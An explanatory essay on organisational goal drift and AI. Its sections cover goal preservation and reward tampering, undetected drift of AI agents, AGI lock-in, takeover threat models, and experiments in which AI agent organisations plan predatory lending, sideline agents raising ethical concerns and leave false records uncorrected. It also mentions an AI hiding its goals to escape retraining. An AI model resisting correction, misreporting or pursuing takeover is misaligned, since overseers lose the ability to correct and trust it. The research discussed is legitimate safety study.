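Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, were probably beyond any single company. The government regulation Anthropic had hoped for had not arrived. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while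 its competitors raced ahead.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment raising the alarm. A harsher reading is that the pledge only mattered if keeping it would hurt Anthropic, and that Anthropic gave it up when such harm became likely. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so competition was not a surprise.

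Merton's account can support either side. On the critics' view, staying at the frontier was a means of making AI safer, and it became an end that took priority over a safety rule. On Anthropic's view, the pause was only a means, and keeping a rule that no longer served its purpose would have been the mistake Merton described in bureaucrats. Leaders could sincerely give Anthropic's reasons whether or not their goals had drifted, which makes drift hard to detect from outside, and often from inside as well.

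### Why an AI might protect its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI would try to keep its goals as they are. Suppose an AI's goal is to collect and preserve books, and it could rewrite itself to enjoy burning them instead. Its future self would then burn the collection, which is a terrible outcome judged by the AI's present goal, so it refuses to make the change. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent pursue it too.

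In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro says that a self-improving system would first try to make its goals clear. A chess program that also plays draughts has to decide how much each game matters. It can record the answer in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Organisations seldom define their goals this precisely, and vague goals are easier to reinterpret.

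*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when Omohundro's argument holds. In one example, an AI plays chess by typing moves into a program and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

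These figures are invented. The agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further 0.9, so a steady value of r at every step is worth r ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10r, in total. It expects to earn 0.6 a step if it keeps trying to win. With the new utility function, it would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1 a step.

| How the agent values the future | Keeps its goal | Replaces its goal | Result |
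|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| By its present goal, ignoring how the change affects its later play | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| By its present goal, predicting how it will play after the change | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless only for the kind of agent in the last row, which predicts the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. Such an agent can still rewrite itself to think faster, because a faster version would serve the same goal. It would therefore have what the 2012 commenter said organisations lack. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Hibbard's result did not rule out other, equally good strategies that would change the goal.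 Everitt and colleagues ruled these out for their agents, except where the change makes no practical difference.

"Harmless" here means only that the agent will not make changes that are bad by its present goal. If that goal is misaligned, preserving it keeps the agent misaligned. An agent can also cheat without changing its goal. If the chess program's goal is a high reward, it might tamper with the signal that delivers the reward.

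Organisations tend to fail both conditions in the proof. The directors who judge a change of purpose ten years later often joined because they liked the new purpose, so the organisation ends up judging the change by its new goals instead of its old ones. A manager who hires thirty fundraisers seldom works out how they will use their influence. Founders may satisfy both conditions, which is why they write charters, but they cannot make their successors do so.

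### Whether real AI systems would manage it

An agent can have a motive to preserve its goals without being able to do so. Another commenter in the 2012 thread described keeping goals stable under self-modification as the hard problem that worried the Singularity Institute. The agents in the proof have a utility function that they can copy exactly. Today's AI systems are neural networks that acquire their goals in training, in a form that nobody can yet read out reliably. An AI that trained a more capable successor would have to give it the right goals, which is the problem human developers have now. If it could not solve that problem, it might have reason not to build the successor.

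AI agents may also drift in ordinary use. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, Westover, Khandelwal and a co-author describe a scenario in which agents accumulate long memories that take them further from the conditions of their training. Their goals shift, and developers correct the agents they catch. The others stay in use, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time. Suppose that 5 per cent of the aligned agents drift each month and developers catch nine tenths of them. Another 0.5 per cent of the aligned agents then become misaligned unnoticed each month. If developers never catch them later, about 39 per cent of all the agents are secretly misaligned after 100 months.

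This scenario is hypothetical, and developers could prevent it by deleting the memories, though that would make the AI somewhat less useful. If the scenario is right, an AI's drift may offer people less protection than an organisation's does. A drifting organisation usually moves towards what its leaders and staff want, such as salaries, status and an easier life. These aims may be selfish, but they are human, and nothing comparable pulls a drifting AI towards goals that people could accept.

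### Institutions that could keep their goals for millions of years

An organisation might instead use AI to stop its own goals from drifting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and claim that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

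A written charter, they argue, records very little of what its writers thought, so later readers have to guess how it applies to situations the writers never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that had discussed the goal at length with the founders, and start up a fresh copy whenever a hard question arose. Digital copies need not decay, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster.

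The institution also needs staff who carry out the goal. Human staff have other desires, and they age, die and hand over to people with different views. Totalitarian states have struggled especially with such handovers. AI systems could do all the essential work without ageing, and the institution could reset them to an earlier, tested state as often as needed.

Learning is harder to deal with. A system that acts in the world has to learn new facts, and if its values are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in people, learning may change them. Copying data perfectly is no protection, because here the change comes from the system working as it should. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies:

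- Systems that have learned little could supervise systems that have learned a lot.
- For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the evidence, and investigate if they disagreed.
- It could settle random differences by majority vote.
- As a last resort, it could avoid any argument that tended to change its systems' minds, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy or technology.

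Voting works very well against random drift. If each copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 0.7 per cent with three copies and about six in a million with eleven. But as with the nine directors, voting fails if a new fact pushes every copy the same way. The last remedy on the list would still work then, but only by making the institution unable to learn that it was wrong.

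The three consider the arguments about storage solid, but are less certain that anyone can give AGI the intended goals and keep them stable. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. Their claim about very long periods also assumes that the institution faces no serious rival, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They argue that such lasting stability is feasible, not that it will happen.

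People could use this kind of lock-in to protect elections or basic rights while leaving everything else open to change. But locking in a misaligned goal could be an existential catastrophe. The organisation would then be as persistent as the AI that Omohundro described, and people could no longer wait for its goals to change with the next generation of leaders. If developers build AGI but cannot control its goals, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than we are to return to institutions that change as their members do.

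## What restrains an organisation and might not restrain an AI

An organisation that kept a harmful goal for centuries would still have to act through people who might refuse and among rivals who might fight back. The LessWrong commenter who thought an unfriendly AI would be more dangerous gave restraints like these as part of the reason. All of them have failed at times, and how they failed helps predict whether they would restrain an AI.

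### Members who refuse, leak or leave

A plan that horrifies an organisation's members is hard to carry out, because the leaders need their help. Arbital notes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people, who might balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips, as Bostrom's imaginary machine would do. Companies rarely act in unison against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders, although a board of directors could conceivably manoeuvre itself into such a plan.

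This protection is strongest when the members would be among the victims, and much weaker when the victims are outsiders. In July 1942 a German police battalion of about 500 men received orders to shoot Jewish women, children and old people in Józefów, in occupied Poland. Their commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning in *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen accepted at once, though others found ways to avoid shooting later in the day. The battalion killed about 1,500 people.

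One person can leak a secret. Suppose each person who knows about a secret crime has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it each year. The secret then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting five years if ten people know it, and practically none if 200 do. A secretive organisation therefore has good reason to tell its staff only about their own part of the work, as Biopreparat did.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the cases that the companies had not disclosed themselves, employees exposed about 17 per cent, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. About four fifths of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

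Unlike an organisation, a misaligned AI would have no members with human interests. The engineers who run it could refuse to help if they noticed what it was doing, but their refusal would restrain it only if it still needed them.

### Leaders who can go to prison

When an organisation commits a crime, most of the benefit goes to the organisation and much of the risk falls on whoever gave the order. Arbital's example is a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. Suppose the murder is worth $1 billion to the shareholders, and the executive who arranges it owns a thousandth of the shares. That executive would gain $1 million but might spend life in prison, so the only person who can arrange the murder has a strong reason not to.

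The law often fails to put an organisation's leaders at risk of punishment. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated but did not charge them, and its later racketeering case was civil, so it could not send anybody to prison. Liability also requires a court with power over the accused. Heads of state have rarely faced one until they lost a war or lost office, and a ruler who expects a trial has an extra reason to stay in power.

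Threatening executives works because they value their private lives more than the company's profits. An AI might have nothing comparable to lose. Its developers could threaten to retrain it or switch it off, but it might then hide its goal instead of giving it up.

### Rivals and governments of equal ability

A company has to deal with other companies of its own size, alliances of companies, governments, trading partners and the public. Arbital stresses that the people in all of these groups think as fast as the company's own staff and at least as well. Standard Oil once controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining, but the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up in 1911.

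This restraint fails when there is no equally powerful rival nearby, as in Bengal after 1765, where the East India Company had an army and the right to collect taxes. It also fails when rivals cooperate, as the American cigarette makers did when they agreed not to compete on safety. And it can come too late. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Vietnam's army did not drive it from power until 1979.

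Rivalry can even create danger. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons because they feared each other.

An AI much more capable than people would have no human equals, but other AI systems might restrain it if they were about as capable and did not side with it.

### Acting at human speed

Adding people to an organisation does not make any of them think faster, so its opponents usually have time to notice what it is doing and respond. They have less time when the organisation acts through machines. A nuclear missile, for example, can fly from Russia to the United States in about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

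Very slow harm can also escape notice. Smokers often fall ill decades after they start, which made it easier for cigarette companies to deny that smoking was the cause.

A government would be quick to pass a new law in three months. In that time, an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do 25 years' worth of thinking. It would still have to wait for deliveries, experiments and people, so its advantage would be greatest in work done entirely on computers, such as writing software or breaking into other systems.

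### How long companies last

Most companies also disappear sooner than people expect. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and dead when it stopped. About half of any group of companies had died after ten years.

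The pattern resembles radioactive decay:

share still alive after t years = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the death rate, and the half-life is 0.693 ÷ λ, so a half-life of ten years means a death rate of about 7 per cent a year. The rate hardly depended on age or industry, so a company listed for thirty years was about as likely to vanish in the next year as one listed for ten. This may not contradict Hannan and Freeman, who expected new organisations to fail more often, because the weakest start-ups never reach the stock market and those that do have just raised money from investors.

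Estimates of the companies' half-life ranged from 7.0 to 11.9 years. The lowest used only companies that both appeared and vanished during the study, so it left out the longest-lived ones. Methods that included the survivors gave estimates of 10.5 to 11.9 years.

Company deaths restrain dangerous organisations less than they seem to, because few of these companies went out of business. Daepp and colleagues attribute 45 per cent of the deaths to mergers and takeovers, and only 8 per cent to bankruptcy or liquidation. Another 18 per cent left the stock market or became private, and 28 per cent fell under "other". A tobacco company that merges with a competitor counts as dead even if its factories keep making cigarettes.

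The largest companies can do the most harm, and Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were bigger when they entered the data survived longer on average. They also calculated that if the world had 100 million companies and a tenth of the survivors died each year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 until 2006. Part of the discrepancy comes from rounding the death rate up to 10 per cent. With a half-life of exactly ten years, nearly 100,000 companies would reach 100 and about 100 would reach 200. But no constant death rate could plausibly explain Kongo Gumi, so some companies must be much less likely to die each year than average.

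Companies may be dying faster than they used to. Boston Consulting Group's *Die Another Day* (2015) estimates that an American listed company has a 32 per cent risk of disappearing within five years, compared with 5 per cent fifty years earlier. The recent figure is equivalent to about 7 per cent a year, in line with Daepp and colleagues. The older figure is doubtful because the consultants used the same database as Daepp and colleagues, which records hardly any deaths before 1975, probably because companies that had already failed were never added.

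Ten years is also long enough to do great damage, and what an organisation built can remain after it ends. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A misaligned AI that copied itself to other computers could likewise keep running after the company that made it had closed.

### Grace's argument about companies

If these restraints explain why companies have not ruined the world, the standard case for worrying about AI ought to mention them. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, made this objection in 2022. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes the usual argument for existential risk ("x-risk") and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". In outline, it then runs:

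1. A company is likely to pursue goals, since goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Its goals are probably terrible by human standards. Nobody knows how to specify what people value, a crude goal such as maximum revenue can work well for a time, and it is hard to give a company exactly the goal one intends.
3. Companies can do far more than any individual. They will either destroy humanity quickly or gain resources until they control the future.
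4. The future is therefore very likely to be bad.

Grace says companies cause problems, but people don't generally regard them as a threat to humanity's existence. If an argument from similar premises concludes that companies are such a threat, it must have a false premise or a missing step, so the same reasoning cannot prove that AI will be a catastrophe.

Grace anticipates the obvious answers: companies consist of people, who can rein them in, or they are not intelligent enough, or they do not pursue their goals consistently enough. Any of these may be right, but the argument about AI then has to include that difference and show that it holds. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, still list the objection as one that needs an explanation. They add a more hopeful version. People avoid domination by companies more competent than any individual, so they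 might also learn which AI systems to trust and make them compete for users.

Grace distinguishes a system that always does whatever best serves its goal from one that only tends to bring the goal about. She imagines AI systems that behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and forecasts but never looks for a way to seize control of the world. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, so customers may prefer this kind of AI too.

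She also doubts that taking over the world is a good way to achieve most goals, because it is so difficult and takes so many resources. An agent might be able to get 60 per cent of what it wants by working within the law. If a takeover would give it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, the attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. The restraints on a company keep that chance close to zero. Whether an attempt makes sense for an AI depends on how far its abilities would raise the chance, and the premises about goals don't establish that.

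Grace's objection shows that the argument is incomplete, and she claims no more than that. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to think a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### Two replies to Grace

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that organisations and AI systems differ in how far they can grow. A company has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it contains only a small fraction of humanity. It might be dangerous if its members coordinated extremely well, but they only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. AI systems do not have these limits.

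Jenner and Treutlein therefore argue that people will keep building more capable AI systems until one could take over, whether or not an AI slightly more capable than a person could. Competition pushes people to do this, since a party whose opponent uses AI to win elections needs a better AI to win. They also reject the hope that systems with modest, inconsistent goals would be safe. A system that reliably achieves something humanity has failed to achieve must find methods nobody has thought of, and many of those would involve gaining resources or manipulating people.

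This reply supplies the missing step, but that step is a prediction that AI will improve faster than people's defences against it. One soldier with a machine gun could defeat a company of Roman legionaries, but no soldier today can conquer a country alone, because the other side has machine guns too. The ability needed for a takeover will keep rising if AI systems improve together and many of them work for people, but not if one system improves much faster than the rest.

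Other critics object that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and the most powerful organisations should pose the largest risks. Governments have also come closer than companies have to both of the outcomes in her third step. They built nuclear arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and perhaps billions more through famine, and some have gained enormous power over their own populations and used it disastrously. No government has ruled everybody or lasted for ever, but new technology could make either possible.

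Companies may also have a good record partly because governments restrain them. No large state would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and it would probably act against a company that threatened to become its rival. The East India Company is some evidence for this, since it behaved worst where it was the government.

Grace's premise that organisations have not ruined the world still holds despite this objection, since governments have not done so either. But it is much less reassuring, because something stronger keeps the organisations in her comparison in check, and it is less clear what would stop the strongest state, or an AI stronger than any state.

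### A company and a paperclip maximiser

Arbital sets out the differences between a company and a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. The list amounts to a longer version of Jenner and Treutlein's reply. Arbital supports it by reasoning, without data, but some evidence now exists for parts of it:

| What a paperclip maximiser could do or want | What supports the claim |
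|---|---|
| Improve its own basic algorithms and get much larger gains from doing so | Some evidence: AI already speeds up AI research, though people still direct the work |
| Think and act much faster than people | Evidence for many tasks on a computer, argument for tasks in the physical world |
| Make one mind bigger, instead of hiring more people who have to talk to each other | Evidence that larger models perform better, argument that this continues far beyond the human level |
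| Run perfectly cooperative copies of itself | Exact copying is a fact, perfect cooperation is an argument |
| Turn a short lead over rival projects into a decisive one | Argument |
| Overcome a lack of money, land or weapons by thinking better | Argument |
| Use tactics that no human has imagined | Evidence from games such as Go, argument elsewhere |
| Want to kill everyone who might oppose it | Neither, since it is part of the thought experiment |

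The claim about a short lead depends on the claims about self-improvement and speed. If the second-best project is two months behind, and the leading AI thinks 100 times as fast as the people on that project, the AI could do almost 17 years of human thinking in those two months. So far the leading AI companies have stayed within months of each other, but none of them has had a system that could improve itself without people.

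A lot also depends on whether thinking can replace material power. Arbital suggests that an AI might work out how proteins fold, use this to design its own organisms or microscopic machines, and then no longer need to bargain with anyone. Companies mostly keep their agreements because they will have to deal with the same partners again, and an agent that could take its partners' resources would not have that reason. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. This was roughly the kind of intellectual feat Arbital describes, but it gave the program no power over anybody. Designing a working organism is much harder, and building one takes a laboratory.

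Arbital's account of companies is also mostly argument, but the evidence for it is better. Arbital argues that companies only sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, because directors and employees will not do everything they could to save them. The figures on company deaths support this. Nearly half of the companies that disappeared did so through mergers and takeovers, which usually need the approval of the directors or shareholders. People will sell a company if the price is good enough, but a paperclip maximiser would not sell itself at any price.

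Arbital then warns against several misuses of the analogy:

- Calling companies "superintelligences" and reasoning from the label is a mistake, because they would be very untypical members of that category.
- People have lived with powerful companies for centuries, but that does not make superintelligent AI harmless. A new thing can resemble a familiar one and still be far more dangerous.
- The analogy does not show that companies are "the real danger" either. Anyone who says so has to argue separately that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely.

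The warning is fair, but someone who studies the harm that companies do doesn't have to refute the case about AI first. Only people who use companies as a reason to ignore AI have to do that. Likewise, the danger of AI is no reason to ignore companies, since a tobacco company is still dangerous even if a paperclip maximiser would be worse.

### A state that removes most of the restraints

A totalitarian state, which demands complete obedience in every part of life, is free of most of the restraints on a company. Its members cannot easily refuse or leave, and those who leak information risk their lives. Its leaders control the courts that might try them, and they have banned or killed their domestic rivals. But they still face foreign rivals, think at human speed, and eventually die.

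*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) asks whether such a state could nevertheless last. Bryan Caplan, an American economist, wrote it as a chapter for a book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He argues that the twentieth century's totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If that is right, a future regime could be less violent and just as secure.

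The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, Caplan noted in draft excerpts on the economics site Econlib (2005). Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to military defeat in less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

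Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands over to successors who believe in it. A regime with free countries as rivals has to let its future leaders learn from those countries, or it falls dangerously behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Foreign rivals therefore restrain a totalitarian state in peacetime as well as in war. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

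A reader of the 2005 post replied that a world government would also lack a foreign enemy, which dictators have often used to justify emergency powers. The lack of an enemy might make a dictatorship less likely to start, but it would not help to end one.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork, and said on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, also based on a very simple calculation. The two estimates may be close, since Caplan's 5 per cent comes to about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly over ten centuries. Neither is based on a record of similar events, because no regime has ever ruled the world.

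80,000 Hours lists three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign competition, resistance at home and succession. AI could weaken all three by giving one state a decisive military lead, finding dissidents before they can organise, and pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. Life-extending drugs, which several rulers have sought, would only postpone the succession.

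Caplan warns that fear of other catastrophes could persuade countries to unite under a government that turns totalitarian, which might be worse than the original threat. 80,000 Hours shares this concern but thinks people may need strong international institutions to prevent some catastrophes, including those that advanced AI might cause. An international body able to stop every dangerous AI project would need broad powers to inspect projects and enforce rules, and if it became totalitarian, there might be no rival left to stop it.

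## Organisations staffed by AI agents

Every organisation described so far needs people, even a totalitarian state that can frighten them into obeying. People take years to train, forget things, think at human speed and eventually leave. Companies have begun to give some of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If agents replaced most of the people in an organisation, several limits on what it can do would disappear.

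### Which limits would go

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that human expertise takes years of training and cannot be copied directly, whereas a company can copy an AI for the price of the computers it runs on. The company can also retrain an AI quickly and run it without rest. A firm with one excellent human negotiator has to compete with other firms to hire 99 more, but if the negotiator is an AI, the firm can start 99 copies the same afternoon.

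The copies would also have the tacit knowledge that passes slowly between people. The firm could replace every agent with a retrained version overnight, which would make reform much easier, but a flaw in the new version would reach every department at once.

Agents can share records more fully than people do. A manager usually hears a summary, whereas an agent could read the complete record, so bad news would be more likely to reach the top. But reading still takes time. If 1,000 agents each write 20 pages a day and each reads everything, every agent would read 20,000 pages a day, and the organisation would pay for 20 million pages of reading. Large groups of agents will therefore still need managers and summaries, and will lose some information through them.

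Copies are also poor at checking each other because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the average of 100 copies' guesses would typically have an error only about 10 per cent smaller than a single copy's guess.

### What might follow if most workers were copies

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, examined an early version of this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The paper discusses emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains and do not exist yet. An owner could copy an emulation at will, but copies of a selfish person would still be selfish and might slack, sell secrets or resist deletion at the end of a job.

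Shulman argued that competition would favour emulations that accepted deletion as long as their relatives kept pursuing a shared aim. An owner could look for such emulations by testing many copies in staged situations, then save the state of one that proved loyal and start every worker from that saved state. Deleting the workers after each task would leave little time for their values to change. He called the result a superorganism, a word biologists use for ant colonies, because its members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

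Such a group would cost little to supervise and be unlikely to leak information, so it could outcompete ordinary firms. Shulman thought this increased the risk that superorganisms would override human values, but he also thought they could help solve global coordination problems. For example, two governments that distrust each other might both accept inspectors copied from an emulation that each had tested.

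Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay on fully automated firms applies similar reasoning to AI systems more like today's. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, with copies overseeing every team and a central version that takes in what they all learn. A human chief executive, by contrast, sees a tiny part of a large company and relies on reports for the rest. Patel expects automated firms to grow larger than today's companies because coordinating work internally would be so much easier. But he thinks they would still need competition, since a firm that checks its plans only against its own opinions can go badly wrong.

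Software can be copied exactly, and developers already train new models on records of what earlier ones did, but the rest is speculation. Nobody has shown how to combine the experience of thousands of working copies without losing much of it, or that a saved version that passed its owner's tests would stay loyal in a situation the tests didn't cover. Shulman's argument also starts from human minds, and AI systems may not share human fears and loyalties. Experiments so far have involved much smaller groups, and they suggest that agents that behave well separately can behave worse together.

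### An experiment with simulated companies

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared groups of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. Because the groups and the single agents ran on the same model, any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers organised the agents.

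Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Its agents worked as managers, specialists or interns and emailed the colleagues on their contact lists. One agent wrote the final proposal for the client. The researchers based each task on a major case that an American federal agency brought against a company. In one task, a regional bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. This task was based on the case against Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender that paid $335 million to settle accusations that it pursued this goal by steering minority borrowers into more expensive loans. The single agent received the same request and a list of the same roles, and had to imagine a discussion between people in those roles before writing its proposal.

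Another AI model graded each proposal twice, once on business and once on ethics, with scores from 0 to 1. The business score used criteria for judging student consulting competitions, such as innovation and cost savings. For the ethics score, the researchers adapted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The ethics score therefore measures how well the agents followed their developer's standards, which is narrower than whether they behaved ethically.

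The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coding agents approved each other's contributions. One task was to build a system that recommends news articles. Its business score depended on how many views the articles got, and its ethics score depended on how few of those articles were misinformation. Misinformation attracted more views on average. The other task was to build a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the cheapest system would miss many cases. These tasks needed no AI grader, because the researchers could score the finished software by running it on new data.

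The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the organisations did better at business and worse at ethics than the single agent in all three settings. In Shen and colleagues' bank example, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, called the idea predatory lending and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The organisation suggested finding customers in poor districts and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, and it planned how to attract little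 attention from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

### Why the organisations behaved worse

The researchers checked whether refusals caused the gap in ethics scores, since a single agent that refuses a task does no harm and gets a perfect score. On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the organisations. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about a fifth of it. Agents in the organisations refused too, but the other agents stopped emailing them and carried on without them.

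The AI grader may have given the single agents higher scores only because their wording was cautious. To test this, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings but still large, with the organisations averaging 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the AI grader.

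Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none. Size and hierarchy made little difference, but it did matter how many of the agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

After reading the transcripts, the researchers proposed two explanations. The first is that a manager that splits up a task tends to leave some considerations out of its instructions, and here it left out ethics. The second is that an agent asked only for a financial projection produced one without considering how the plan would affect borrowers. This resembles the incomplete targets that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. It also resembles the way Biopreparat kept its staff to their own part of the work, although nobody in the simulated companies was trying to hide anything.

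The agents also failed to correct each other. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from agents who raised ethical concerns, then dropped those agents from the conversation. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague approved it, despite having designed a more balanced system itself. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on reading transcripts, which is weaker evidence than the measurements.

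The effect also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent, the gap between single agents and organisations almost vanished in the consultancy and the sepsis task. On the news task, both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organisation. Organisations built from OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini were often worse at business than a single agent, partly because the agents could not format their emails properly.

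A more basic limit is that the researchers designed the experiment so that business and ethics conflicted. A system that did better at one was therefore likely to do worse at the other, and the results mainly show which compromise each kind of system made. They do not show that AI organisations would behave worse in ordinary work, where an honest plan is often profitable too. Some of the organisations found proposals for the bank with a high ethics score and a reasonable business score. But the conflicts were plausible, since real companies had faced the same ones and put business first.

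### A false record and a hidden flag

Rohit Krishnan found a similar problem without asking the agents to maximise profit. His Strange Loop Canon blog post, *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, describes a simulated service company whose important customer had suffered an outage. Five agents ran the company's operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. If the outage lasted beyond a certain time, the company owed the customer a review and possibly a refund.

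The finance agent wrote a vague note about timing that left out the decision behind the delay. The engineering agent relied on that note and wrote an even vaguer one, and the operations agent then updated the official record. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the record. The billing system still showed that the clock had stopped before the company owed anything. A single agent given the same information kept an accurate record.

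Krishnan had trouble producing this result. The agents were careful when a scenario looked like a test of honesty. They also behaved well when the evidence was clear from the start, or when they all worked from one shared document. He does not say how many times he ran each version, so his work shows that the problem can happen but not how often. The version with the shared document is encouraging, because organisations of agents should be able to share records easily.

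Adding agents to a group can also make it less accurate. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent saw only a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the agents discussed in pairs which country it belonged to. Shaw describes the results in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article from NTT Research, where Tanaka works. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents, and accuracy was highest with 16, about the same with 32, and lower in larger groups.

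One run with the French flag suggests why. Four agents had too little evidence between them to identify the flag, while sixteen agreed on France. Sixty-four split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white, because more of them had pieces that fitted either country, and these agents supported each other. Overall, large groups were less likely than small ones to agree on a wrong answer, but more likely to end up split between two answers.

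Sixteen is not a natural limit on AI organisations. The result comes from groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, working on one task with one way of communicating. In other versions of the game, groups of eight did best when they mixed two models, which fits the point about copies making the same mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about agents in real use.

Making the individual agents more intelligent does not always help either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a game in which agents compete for a limited resource. Whether more sophisticated agents improved the overall result depended on how much of the resource was available per agent. Because those agents were rivals, the game is better evidence about a market full of AI agents than about a company staffed by them.

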